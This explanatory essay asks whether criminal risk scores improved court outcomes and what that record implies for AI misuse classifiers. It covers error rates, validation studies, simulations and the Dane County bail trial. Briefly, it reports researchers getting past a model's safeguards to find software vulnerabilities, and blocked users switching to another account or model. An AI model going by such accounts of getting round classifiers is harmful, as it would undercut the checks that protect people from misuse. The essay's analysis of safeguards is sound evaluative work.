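# Did criminal risk assessment instruments improve outcomes, and what evidence should AI safety classifiers need?

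## Risk scores, safety classifiers and what it means to improve an outcome

A risk assessment instrument is a fixed formula that turns facts about a person, such as age and criminal record, into a score for the chance of a future event. Courts in the United States use these scores to help decide who goes home before trial, how long a sentence should be and who gets parole. Similarly, a misuse classifier is a second model that scores requests to a company's main AI model, or the main model's answers, and flags or blocks those that score as dangerous. Automated moderation gates on social media work in a similar way, removing, holding or limiting posts without a person deciding first.

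Risk scores and safety classifiers both make predictions about a person or a message, and an institution then acts on them. A court may keep a defendant in jail, or a company may report a user to the police. Courts have used risk scores long enough for researchers to study the results, and randomised trials have mostly found little effect on crime, court attendance or detention. That record bears on how much evidence a safety classifier should need before anyone relies on it for similarly serious decisions.

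Judges often set bail within minutes, and defendants who cannot pay it wait in jail even though the law presumes them innocent. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), reformers expected data-driven tools to make decisions more uniform and to reserve jail for the people most likely to offend, often with the stated aim of reducing incarceration.

### From an arrest to a bail decision

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the most widely used American instrument for pretrial decisions. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, created it in 2013 from 1.5 million case records. Only about half of the records were usable, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts use the PSA. In the other cases, the person had stayed in detention or the data were incomplete.

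The PSA uses nine facts: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, any other pending charge, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. It does not use race or gender. Each fact carries points, and APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists which facts count towards which prediction. Four count towards the score for missing court, seven towards the score for a new arrest and five towards the prediction of a new violent arrest. The first two totals are converted to scores from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk, and the violence total is converted to a yes-or-no flag. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate the scores by hand or to merge them into one.

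The recommendation comes from a separate local policy, not from the PSA itself. Dane County, Wisconsin, calls its policy the Decision Making Framework. It combines the three PSA results with local law, values and resources, and it does not bind the judge (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*). Some people charged with misdemeanours there can pay a standard bail and leave at once. Those who cannot pay, and everyone charged with a felony, go before a court commissioner, who chooses between a "signature bond" (release on a written promise to return) and cash bail.

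*Data-Driven Tools Increasingly Aid Judges In Pretrial Jail Decisions* (WisContext, 2019) describes a 27-year-old defendant who had three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them over an assault on his fiancée, and had missed a court date. County rules called for a hearing within 48 hours of arrest unless another hold applied, but he waited 11 days. His PSA scores were 3 out of 6 for a new arrest and 4 out of 6 for missing court, with no violence flag. The recommendation was a signature bond without conditions. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash, which his lawyer doubted he could raise. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the recommendation.

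Commissioners in Dane County see the risk assessment's recommendation and a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and may hear about the defendant's job, family and years in the area. They may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). A decision that departs from it is called an override.

What happened next shows how hard the outcome itself can be to define. The man came to court two months later with no new offence on his record. In October he missed his sentencing hearing because he thought it was in the afternoon, but he turned up later the same day, and the court dropped its plan to issue a warrant. APPR counts a failure to appear only when the court responds to the absence with a warrant or something similar, so it is doubtful that his would be counted.

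### From a request to a refusal, a ban or a police report

The AI company Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a rival). To build the biology classifier, staff wrote a "constitution" of rules about allowed and restricted content, used it to produce training examples, and trained a small model on those examples (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

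Suppose a user asks Fable 5 for code that exploits a flaw in a company's server. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including the user's message, files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. If the request crosses the classifier's threshold for action, it goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the user sees a notice of the switch. Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that if the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. At launch, Anthropic reported that fallbacks to Opus affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

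For most users the matter ends there. Harsher steps usually involve human reviewers. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, automated systems flag an account, and trained staff then read the conversation in context and consider the user's earlier behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the reviewers may dismiss the flag, ban the user (who can appeal) or send the case on for deeper investigation. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police.

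The last of those decisions went wrong in a case that became public in February 2026. OpenAI's systems had flagged an account in June 2025 and reviewers had banned its owner, but nobody had told the police. About eight months later, police allege, the same person killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral. OpenAI has since loosened the criteria its reviewers use to decide whether to call the police, and she wrote that it would now report the same account.

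In court, a person decides every case and uses the risk score as advice. With a misuse classifier, the first decision, whether to block an answer, is usually automated, and staff get involved only when the company is considering a more serious action.

### Counting errors in a thousand cases

Every threshold produces two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a harmless case that the system flags, and a false negative is a harmful case that it misses. The table gives an invented example of 1,000 defendants, 100 of whom would be arrested again if the court released them all.

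| | Would be arrested again | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate, meaning the share of all cases in which the event occurs, is 10 percent. WisContext reports a similar rate for Kentucky, where 10.6 percent of released defendants committed a new crime in the first eighteen months of the PSA. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system wrongly flags, here 200 of 900, or 22 percent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, here 50 of 250, or 20 percent. So four in five flagged cases are harmless, even though the system wrongly flags fewer than a quarter of all harmless cases.

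Overall accuracy is a poor guide when the event is rare. The tool in the example gets 750 of 1,000 cases right, while a rule that flagged nobody would be useless but get 900 right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) warn of this problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges. The problem gets worse as the event gets rarer. In Kentucky, 1.1 percent of released defendants committed a new violent crime. At that base rate, with the error rates in the table, only about one flag in forty would be correct. Dangerous misuse of AI models is probably rarer still.

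Lowering the threshold catches more of the harmful cases but also flags more of the harmless ones. In the example, a lower threshold might catch 70 of the 100 harmful cases while wrongly flagging about 360 of the 900 harmless ones. Statistics alone can't determine which threshold is better, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice as a question of values. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such choice, a "safety margin" of requests that its classifiers block even though they are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

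Researchers use the AUC, short for "area under the curve", to compare scores without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A score with an AUC of about 0.7 would produce a table much like the one above. The AUC measures only ranking. Few studies of court instruments report calibration, which is whether predicted risks match actual rates, so that a predicted risk of 10 percent corresponds to an actual rate of 10 percent.

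A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, whereas changing the threshold reduces one kind by increasing the other. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained its biology classifier and cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its own tests. The company attributes the drop both to the classifier distinguishing between requests more finely and to a shifted boundary. Outsiders can't determine how much each contributed from the number of fallbacks without the corresponding rate of missed requests.

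The data also have a deeper gap, because courts see what released defendants do but not what detained defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, identifies it as the key difficulty, since nobody can observe how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. AI companies face the same problem when they block a request, because they don't see what the user would have done with the answer.

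### From an accurate score to a better outcome

Even perfect knowledge of these error rates would not show that a system does any good. Four things have to hold in sequence. The score must be accurate, it must change decisions, the changed decisions must change behaviour, and the gains must exceed the costs. A rough formula makes the dependence plain:

net gain = N × c × r × b − K

N is the number of cases, c the share of cases in which the score changes the decision, r the share of those changed decisions that improve behaviour minus the share that worsen it, b the benefit of each improvement, and K the total cost. Accuracy affects r, because an accurate score directs the changes towards the right people. If c or r is zero, behaviour does not improve overall, however accurate the score, and the costs remain.

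If judges without the score would already have set cash bail for 230 of the 250 flagged defendants in the table, the score changes 20 decisions. At a precision of 20 percent, four of those 20 people would have been arrested again. If half of the 20 post bail and behave as they would have on a signature bond, the court jails the other ten. This prevents two arrests per 1,000 cases, and eight of the ten people jailed would not have been arrested.

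An uninformative risk score can still lower crime by frightening judges into jailing more people, but a court could get the same result by jailing more people at random. A score is supposed to help judges make better choices about whom to jail. A score may also leave decisions unchanged, either because judges override its recommendation or because they would have made the same decision without it. Similarly, an AI classifier may block a request that the main model would have refused anyway, because developers also train models to decline dangerous requests.

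Behaviour is the link people most easily take for granted. A responder is a person whose behaviour depends on the decision made about them, and many people are not responders. The Dane County defendant who got the time of his hearing wrong might have responded to a text message that morning, but a cash bond probably would not have corrected his mistake. For AI systems the main threat is substitution, in which a blocked person reaches the same end by another route. The person in the Tumbler Ridge case had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the person's name became public. A blocked person can also switch to another model. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it find software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic then found in tests that several less capable models could find the same ones. Anthropic argued that the bypass had therefore exposed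 little, but the same reasoning implies that blocking those particular requests protects little.

Even a short stay in jail can make a defendant lose a job or a home, and can push an innocent person to plead guilty. Classifiers impose smaller burdens on far more people. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and after the August update the company still described the model as unsuitable for professional biology research. The classifier it trained to stop the Amazon technique blocked it in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Some of these burdens are temporary. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that cybersecurity interventions in its coding product later fell by about 60 percent per session, partly because the company had begun allowing users to search for vulnerabilities.

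Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide the research on courts into three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than an unaided human, and what happens when a human decides with its help. An answer to one does not settle the others. A tool may predict fairly well and still do worse than judges, who see things that no database records, such as remorse. It may predict better than judges and still fail to improve their decisions, because they ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases. Judges may also have aims besides prediction, such as deterrence or retribution in sentencing, so a better forecast need not change the decision.

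The division needs some adjustment for AI classifiers. When software blocks a request, there is often no human decision to compare it with, so the useful comparison is between the whole service with and without the classifier. When staff review flagged accounts, the question about humans and tools together applies much as it does in court.

A validation study measures how well a score predicts the event it is meant to predict, while an impact study measures whether outcomes changed because the score was used. Validation is much easier, since it needs only scores and later records for people the courts released. By 2020, several jurisdictions had completed validation studies of the PSA. Greiner and colleagues, then three years into their randomised trial in Dane County, had roughly a fifth of the information they expected from it.

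## Accuracy studies and simulations: the case for expecting benefits

The case for risk scores starts with validation studies, most of which find that the scores predict modestly better than chance.

### How well the scores predict

*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six American pretrial instruments, including the PSA. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that AUCs in that review ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. An AUC of 0.64 means that a randomly chosen defendant who missed court has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one who did not about 64 times in 100. Accuracy was broadly similar across racial groups, except in three comparisons where the tools were notably less accurate for defendants of colour.

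The range is wider for sentencing. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) reviewed 36 studies covering nearly 600,000 people in seven countries. They gave most weight to 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no author who had helped to develop the tool. AUCs in those studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. The tool with the most evidence, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.69. Small studies and studies by a tool's own developers tended to report higher AUCs, and government agencies often commission developers to evaluate their own tools. Of the 11 tools in the review, two had no eligible validation study, and only the developers had validated another two.

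The two reviews describe similar numbers in different words. Desmarais and colleagues call the accuracy they found "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call theirs poor to moderate. Part of the difference comes from a labelling convention. *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*, a guide from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, lists the usual labels for risk assessments, under which an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70 is good and 0.71 or above is excellent. By that standard, a tool can rank nearly three pairs in ten the wrong way round and be rated excellent. Fazel and colleagues declined to use fixed cut-offs because researchers draw them inconsistently and the accuracy a court needs depends on what it does with the score.

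Only two of the 36 sentencing studies reported calibration, both for Static-99, an instrument that predicts sexual reoffending. In the larger study, which followed 17,455 men, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In the smaller one the ratio was 1.3, with a margin of error that included perfect calibration. A court that imprisons people because their risk is above some level needs to know whether the stated risk is accurate. Fazel and colleagues point out that even a tool that ranked everyone perfectly could be badly wrong about how often its "high risk" group reoffends.

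They also rated 14 of the 16 larger studies as having a high risk of bias. Many of the American researchers could see only one state's records, so they lost track of anyone who moved away. Others dropped some participants from the analysis or handled differences in follow-up time badly. The checklist used for these ratings comes from medicine, and Fazel and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too strict for studies of crime.

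For a defendant, the share of correct flags matters more than the AUC. *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a guide from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, reports that between 8.6 and 11 percent of released people with the PSA's violence flag were arrested on a new violent charge within six months. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) puts the usual rate of violent rearrest before trial between less than 1 percent and 3 percent. Flagged people therefore have several times the average risk, but about nine in ten of them have no violent arrest in that period.

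It is unclear how much machine learning could improve the accuracy of court instruments. Most of them add up points for a few facts, while machine learning helps most with richer data, such as images or text. *Predicting criminal offence in adolescents who exhibit antisocial behaviour* cites an earlier review in which 12 machine-learning models of reoffending had an average AUC of 0.74. The paper's own models, for teenagers with antisocial behaviour, reached 0.85, but differences in data and outcome make it hard to say what a court could expect.

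### Arrests as a measure of crime

Most validation studies count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending. Police records miss unreported crimes and include arrests of innocent people, and the number of arrests depends partly on how many officers a neighbourhood has. Two people who behave the same way can therefore have different recorded outcomes. If the police arrest one group more readily than another, a model trained on arrests will give that group higher scores, and those scores can lead to still closer attention.

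Missed court dates depend less on policing than arrests do, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that test predictions of them. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, who defend the instruments, want researchers to add convictions, filed charges and people's own reports of what they did. Each of these measures also has gaps. A conviction, for example, is better evidence of guilt than an arrest, but convictions leave out crimes the prosecution could not prove.

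The best-known dispute about risk scores has the same weakness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial instrument, in Broward County, Florida. It reported that black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. Defenders of COMPAS replied that a given label meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. Alexandra Chouldechova showed that an imperfect tool cannot have equal error rates and equally meaningful labels when the groups' base rates differ (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025, *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*). Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend and 300 of 1,000 in another, and that in both groups the tool flags 60 percent of reoffenders and 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend. The tool wrongly flags 200 of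 the 500 people who do not reoffend in the first group, or 40 percent, but only 120 of the 700 in the second, or 17 percent. Statistics can't settle which kind of equality a court should prefer. The base rates are also uncertain, because reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*).

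### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even with a good measure of reoffending, a person's score can depend on which of several equally good models an institution chooses. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines this problem in RisCanvi, an instrument that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to inform decisions such as parole. RisCanvi combines 43 facts about a prisoner into a rating of low, medium or high risk. Some facts are fixed, such as age at first offence, and others can change, such as education.

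RisCanvi counts people as reoffenders if, within five years of release, they commit a new crime and go back to prison to serve a sentence for it. It does not rely on rearrest. Applying this definition takes some legal work, because courts are slow and some people return to prison for crimes they committed before their first sentence. Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a program, checked its results with specialists at Catalonia's justice department, and applied it to about 17,500 releases.

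In a test on the 1,881 people released in 2019, RisCanvi classified 71.5 percent correctly. But only 29 percent went back to prison, so a rule that predicted nobody would return would have done about as well. RisCanvi missed 84 percent of the people who returned.

With the new data, the researchers built 78 simple scoring models that were almost equally accurate and had similar gaps in error rates between groups. Two models picked at random agreed on about 91 percent of people. But for roughly 30 percent of people, at least one model disagreed with the rest, usually because the person's score was close to the threshold. Whether the system flagged such a person would depend on which of the 78 models the prison service had installed. Earlier studies of other data, including COMPAS data, often found more disagreement.

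Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. For prisoners released in 2019, this rule was right 71.2 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as RisCanvi. It missed 31 percent of the people who returned to prison, while RisCanvi missed 84 percent. It also wrongly flagged 28 percent of those who did not return, while RisCanvi wrongly flagged 5 percent. A prison service that compared only overall accuracy would miss these differences.

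### Lay people against algorithms

An instrument with mediocre accuracy could still be worth using if judges predict less accurately. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin argue that courts will assess risk with or without an instrument, so it is fair to compare instruments with unaided human judgement rather than with perfect prediction. They cite decades of research, in many fields, in which statistical predictions were more accurate than human ones.

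One way to compare human and algorithmic predictions is to test both on the same cases. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited members of the public online, showed them short descriptions of defendants, and asked them to predict who would reoffend. The participants had no expertise in criminal justice, but they did about as well as COMPAS, which is right about 65 percent of the time. Campaigners who want courts to abandon risk scores often cite this result.

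After each prediction, however, the participants learned whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to work out how common reoffending was and which facts mattered. Judges may not hear for months how a released defendant behaved, and they never learn how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. When Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in 2020 without immediate feedback, people did considerably worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore think the first experiment's design probably explains why people did well in it.

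The experiments also made the task easier by showing people only a few relevant facts. A judge has to pick these out from police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner in court, but may also notice something important that was never in the data. The experiments can show that a formula does better than lay people with a short list of facts, but not how it compares with a judge in a courtroom.

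### The New York simulation

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published a study that used New York City records to compare an algorithm with judges' decisions. Judges there decide whether to release defendants by predicting whether they will come back to court. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), who later analysed the same records in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, report that the city's police made about 1.46 million arrests between November 2008 and November 2013, and that about 758,000 of these led to a release decision.

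Kleinberg and colleagues first trained a model to predict how defendants would behave if released. The model was a series of decision trees, each of which corrected errors left by the earlier ones. The main outcome was failure to appear in court, so most of what the study counts as "crime" is missed court dates.

They then had to deal with the selective labels problem. There was no record of what jailed defendants would have done if released, and they might not have behaved like released defendants with the same age, charge and record. Suppose two men look identical in the data, but one arrives with an employer who vouches for him and the other threatens a witness in the corridor. The judge releases the first and jails the second. If researchers assume the second man would have behaved like the first, they will underestimate his risk and overrate an algorithm that releases him.

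The solution was to compare judges who differed in leniency. Within a courtroom and shift, chance largely determined which judge heard a case, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. If lenient judges release 900 of every 1,000 defendants and strict judges release 800, the researchers can start with the lenient judges' 900, whose outcomes are all known, and remove the 100 the algorithm rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. That leaves 800 released people, the same number as under the strict judges. If fewer of them missed court than among the strict judges' 800, the algorithm was better than the strict judges at selecting whom to jail.

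This method can test only an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judges did. To simulate a policy for the whole city, the researchers had to make assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. They tried several, including some in which judges had seen signs of danger that the data did not record.

In one simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges had, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. Under the second option, a city that had been jailing 300 of every 1,000 defendants could jail as few as about 174. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

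The gains were possible because judges sorted defendants poorly. Among the riskiest defendants, the chance of release hardly fell as predicted risk rose. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous.

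Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions rather than predict defendants' behavior. Even this model did better than the judges, probably because it copied their general habits without their inconsistency from case to case. This suggests that the judges had useful knowledge but applied it unevenly.

A score can improve on decisions like these without being very accurate. The model that Rambachan and Ludwig later built from the New York data had an AUC of only 0.69, within the range for ordinary pretrial instruments.

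### When judges have other aims

A judge who departs from an algorithm's ranking has not necessarily made a mistake. The judge may know that a defendant is likely to miss court and release her anyway, because in jail she would lose her job or leave her children without a carer. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem. The algorithm is trained and evaluated on one aim, while the judge may be pursuing several.

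Kleinberg and colleagues limited the problem by choosing pretrial release, where judges decide a narrower legal question than in sentencing. Their results also held when they allowed that judges might care about defendants' jobs or marriages. But they still had to assume that all judges valued release and detention in the same way and had equally good private information, according to *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan 2022; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024).

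Rambachan dropped those assumptions and tested each judge separately. One version of the test allows for judges who treat defendants differently because of their race or age, for any reason. It assumes that other facts, such as an earlier missed court date, affect the decision only by changing the judge's estimate of risk. Without some restriction of this kind, any pattern of decisions could be explained as a preference, and no data could reveal a mistake.

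The test looks for judges who release higher-risk defendants while jailing lower-risk ones. Suppose a judge releases one set of defendants, 40 percent of whom miss court, and jails another set of the same race and age group. More lenient judges released many people like those in the second set, and those people's court records show that at most 30 percent of the jailed defendants would have missed court. No consistent preference or private information could justify both choices, so if the assumption about preferences is correct, the judge must have misjudged the risk.

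Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. About half failed when tested individually. Running 25 tests will produce some failures by chance, but after they corrected for this, 20 to 32 percent of the judges still failed, depending on which facts the researchers allowed to affect the judges' preferences. The share rose to at least 64 percent when the researchers counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as a bad outcome. That figure is harder to interpret, because judges who were asked to predict court attendance may have paid little attention to the risk of arrest.

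The judges who failed distinguished too little between low-risk and high-risk defendants. Their clearest errors all involved people in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. For defendants in between, the researchers found no judge whose decisions were inconsistent with accurate predictions.

Rambachan simulated two ways a court might use a score. In the first, an algorithm replaced these judges' decisions only for defendants with the highest and lowest scores. On a measure that combined missed court dates with the amount of detention, results were at least as good as before and up to 20 percent better. In the second, the algorithm replaced judges completely. The result then depended on how much weight society gives to each of those harms, and under some weightings it was up to 25 percent worse. One plausible reason is that the formula has little information to separate defendants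 in the middle of the range, while judges know things about them that it leaves out.

The conclusion still depends on the assumption about judges' preferences. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which the data do not record. If a judge is reluctant to jail people with families, and those people are also more likely to miss court, the judge could fail the test without misjudging anyone's risk.

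### From simulated gains to real ones

The New York studies give good reason to think that better decisions were possible, but they can't show that giving judges a score would have produced them, because the simulations treat the algorithm's choice as final. In practice the judge still decides, so Rambachan and Ludwig call it a "thought exercise" to suppose that judges follow a tool "with 100% fidelity".

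In terms of the earlier formula for net gain, the simulation assumes that the score changes every decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation. If judges accepted only a fifth of those changes, at random, the simulated 24.7 percent reduction in crime would shrink to about 5 percent. If they followed recommendations to jail high-risk defendants but ignored recommendations to release low-risk ones, the jail population would grow, even with an excellent score.

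The model in a simulation may also differ from the one a court adopts. Kleinberg and colleagues built theirs from New York records and tested it on New York cases, whereas a court that adopts the PSA gets a national points system. In Dane County, the PSA's recommendations alone were less accurate than the judges' decisions. The simulation may also be out of date, because New York overhauled its bail law in 2019 and judges may no longer make the mistakes they made between 2008 and 2013.

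Some simulations handle missing outcomes less carefully. Stevenson and Doleac estimated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had followed every recommendation of a sentencing instrument. They assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the simulation as tentative.

Singh and Castillo make a similar distinction in Catalonia. Their models predict far better than RisCanvi by most measures, but the researchers say a new model still needs testing with the staff who would use it, to see whether the staff understand the scores and make more accurate decisions with them. For courts, the most direct test is to give judges the score in some cases, withhold it in others, and compare what happens to the defendants.

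## Randomised trials of giving judges a score

A trial that gives judges a score in only some cases works best if it picks those cases at random, as a drug trial picks which patients get the drug. Defendants with and without a score should then be alike on average, even in ways that no one recorded. If the two groups' outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the score probably caused the difference.

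The Manhattan Bail Project, published in 1963, and the Philadelphia Bail Experiment, published in 1984 and 1985, tested how bail guidelines affected judges' decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* describes the Dane County trial of the PSA as the first known trial to test how an algorithmic risk score affected judges' decisions in real criminal cases.

### How the Dane County trial worked

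In 2014, officials in Dane County reviewed evidence-based pretrial practices from around the country and concluded that the county might lack an accurate, validated risk tool. They also knew that a tool with a good reputation elsewhere could have mixed or unfair results locally, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024). So they agreed to test the PSA with the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School.

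A clerk numbered each case as the charges came in. In even-numbered cases, the commissioner received a printout with the PSA scores, the criminal history behind them and the recommendation. The lawyers on both sides could see it too. In odd-numbered cases, the software blocked the printout. Prosecutors could not choose a case's number, and everyone in the courtroom could notice if an even-numbered case had no printout. Greiner and colleagues are confident that nearly every case was handled as its number required. The trial covered hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed each case for two years.

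The researchers assigned hearings, not people, to the two groups, so someone arrested three times might have a printout at the first and third hearings but not at the second, where the commissioner might still remember the earlier scores. One commissioner, Hanson, told the researchers that he had become better at guessing the scores when he had no printout. Both problems make the two groups more alike and could hide part of the PSA's effect. The trial measures the effect of one more printout on a commissioner who already knows the tool, and a court that had never used the PSA might respond differently.

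Hanson called the PSA the best tool he had and believed that it improved his decisions. In December 2019, before there were any final results, Greiner asked him what he would say if the printout had no effect on arrests, missed court dates or time in jail. Hanson said he would be "astonished".

### Decisions changed, but outcomes did not

Danser, Greiner and colleagues published the final results in January 2024 in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found that commissioners moved modestly towards the PSA's recommendations. The table shows the commissioners' decisions for defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6.

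| Decision | With the PSA | Without the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond (release without payment) | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

Most people who lost a signature bond got a low cash bail instead. Defendants with low scores tended to get more lenient decisions, so the two shifts partly cancelled out. In the first year's data, commissioners gave signature bonds to 705 of 943 defendants without the PSA and 705 of 948 with it, or about 75 percent in both groups.

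The PSA also made decisions more uniform, as reformers had hoped. In the interim results, bail types and amounts varied much less when commissioners had the printout. Greiner and colleagues call this effect strong and the shift towards the recommendations mild.

None of this measurably changed what defendants did. Defendants were arrested again before their case ended in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. The researchers found neither harm from the PSA nor the benefits the county had hoped for.

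An average can hide opposite effects on different groups. In the first year's data, 84 percent of women received a signature bond with the PSA and 79 percent without it, compared with 72 percent of men with it and 74 percent without. The researchers treat this as only suggestive. The data included just 400 women, and a study that compares many subgroups will find some differences by chance.

### Two possible explanations

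Danser and colleagues offer two explanations for the results, both of which they call their current best guess. One is that the PSA did not sort Dane County's defendants well by risk. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. If a score of 5 means almost the same risk as a score of 2, requiring bail from people with a 5 instead of people with a 2 achieves little.

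The comparison may understate how well the PSA sorts people, because defendants with high scores probably spent more time in jail, where they could not miss court or commit a new offence outside. But a national points system may also work less well in some counties than in others.

The other explanation is that bail had little effect on behaviour. The researchers estimated statistically how each defendant would have behaved under each decision, and concluded that only about 5 percent were responders, people who would do something like miss court or commit a new offence on a signature bond but not with, for example, a low cash bail. The other 95 percent would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided, some causing no trouble even on a signature bond and others getting into trouble even with money at stake.

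If the problem is poor sorting, the county could look for a better score. If the problem is that the commissioner's two bail options usually lead defendants to behave the same way, even a perfect forecast of each defendant's risk would do little good, and the county might do better to change the options. During the study, it had already begun to make text-message reminders of court dates more widely available.

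### What size of effect could the trial detect?

The figures allow a rough estimate of how much the PSA could have reduced arrests. Suppose that 5 percent of the defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 are responders, the same share as in the county as a whole. The PSA moved about 13 in every 100 of these defendants from a signature bond to cash bail. If it did so without regard to who was a responder, the expected reduction in arrests is

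13 points × 0.05 = 0.65 points

or fewer than one arrest for every 100 defendants with that score. Across all defendants the expected effect is smaller still, because commissioners became more lenient towards people with low scores.

A trial needs a very large number of cases to detect an effect of this size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would probably find. By the usual convention, "probably" means an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ cases and an outcome with base rate p, it is approximately

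2.8 × √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Several published analyses of the trial use 1,891 cases from its first year, 943 without the PSA and 948 with it. About 28 percent of these defendants were arrested again. The formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 5.8 percentage points, so the PSA would have had to cut the rearrest rate to about 22 percent for the researchers to have a good chance of detecting the change. About 6 percent of defendants were arrested for a violent offence, and the PSA would have had to halve that rate for the researchers to have the same chance.

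The summary of the final results does not state the number of hearings, but two other figures allow an estimate. The first 12 months produced 2,262 arrests for analysis, and the same pace over the full 30 months would give about 5,650. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* describes its 1,891 cases as around 40 percent of those enrolled, which implies about 4,700. With 5,000 hearings, the minimum detectable effect for new arrests would be about 3.6 points. To detect an effect of 0.65 points, the trial would have needed about 150,000 hearings, or more than 65 years of cases at the first year's pace.

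Danser and colleagues write that the PSA "simply had no effect", which goes further than their data allow. If the final analysis covered about 5,000 hearings, the one-point difference in arrests has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the PSA might have raised the arrest rate by as much as 3.5 points or lowered it by as much as 1.5. A 1.5-point reduction would mean 15 fewer people arrested per 1,000 hearings, which might well be worthwhile because a printout costs little.

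The trial does give good evidence against large benefits. We can be fairly confident that the PSA did not cut new arrests by a quarter, from 28 percent to 21 percent.

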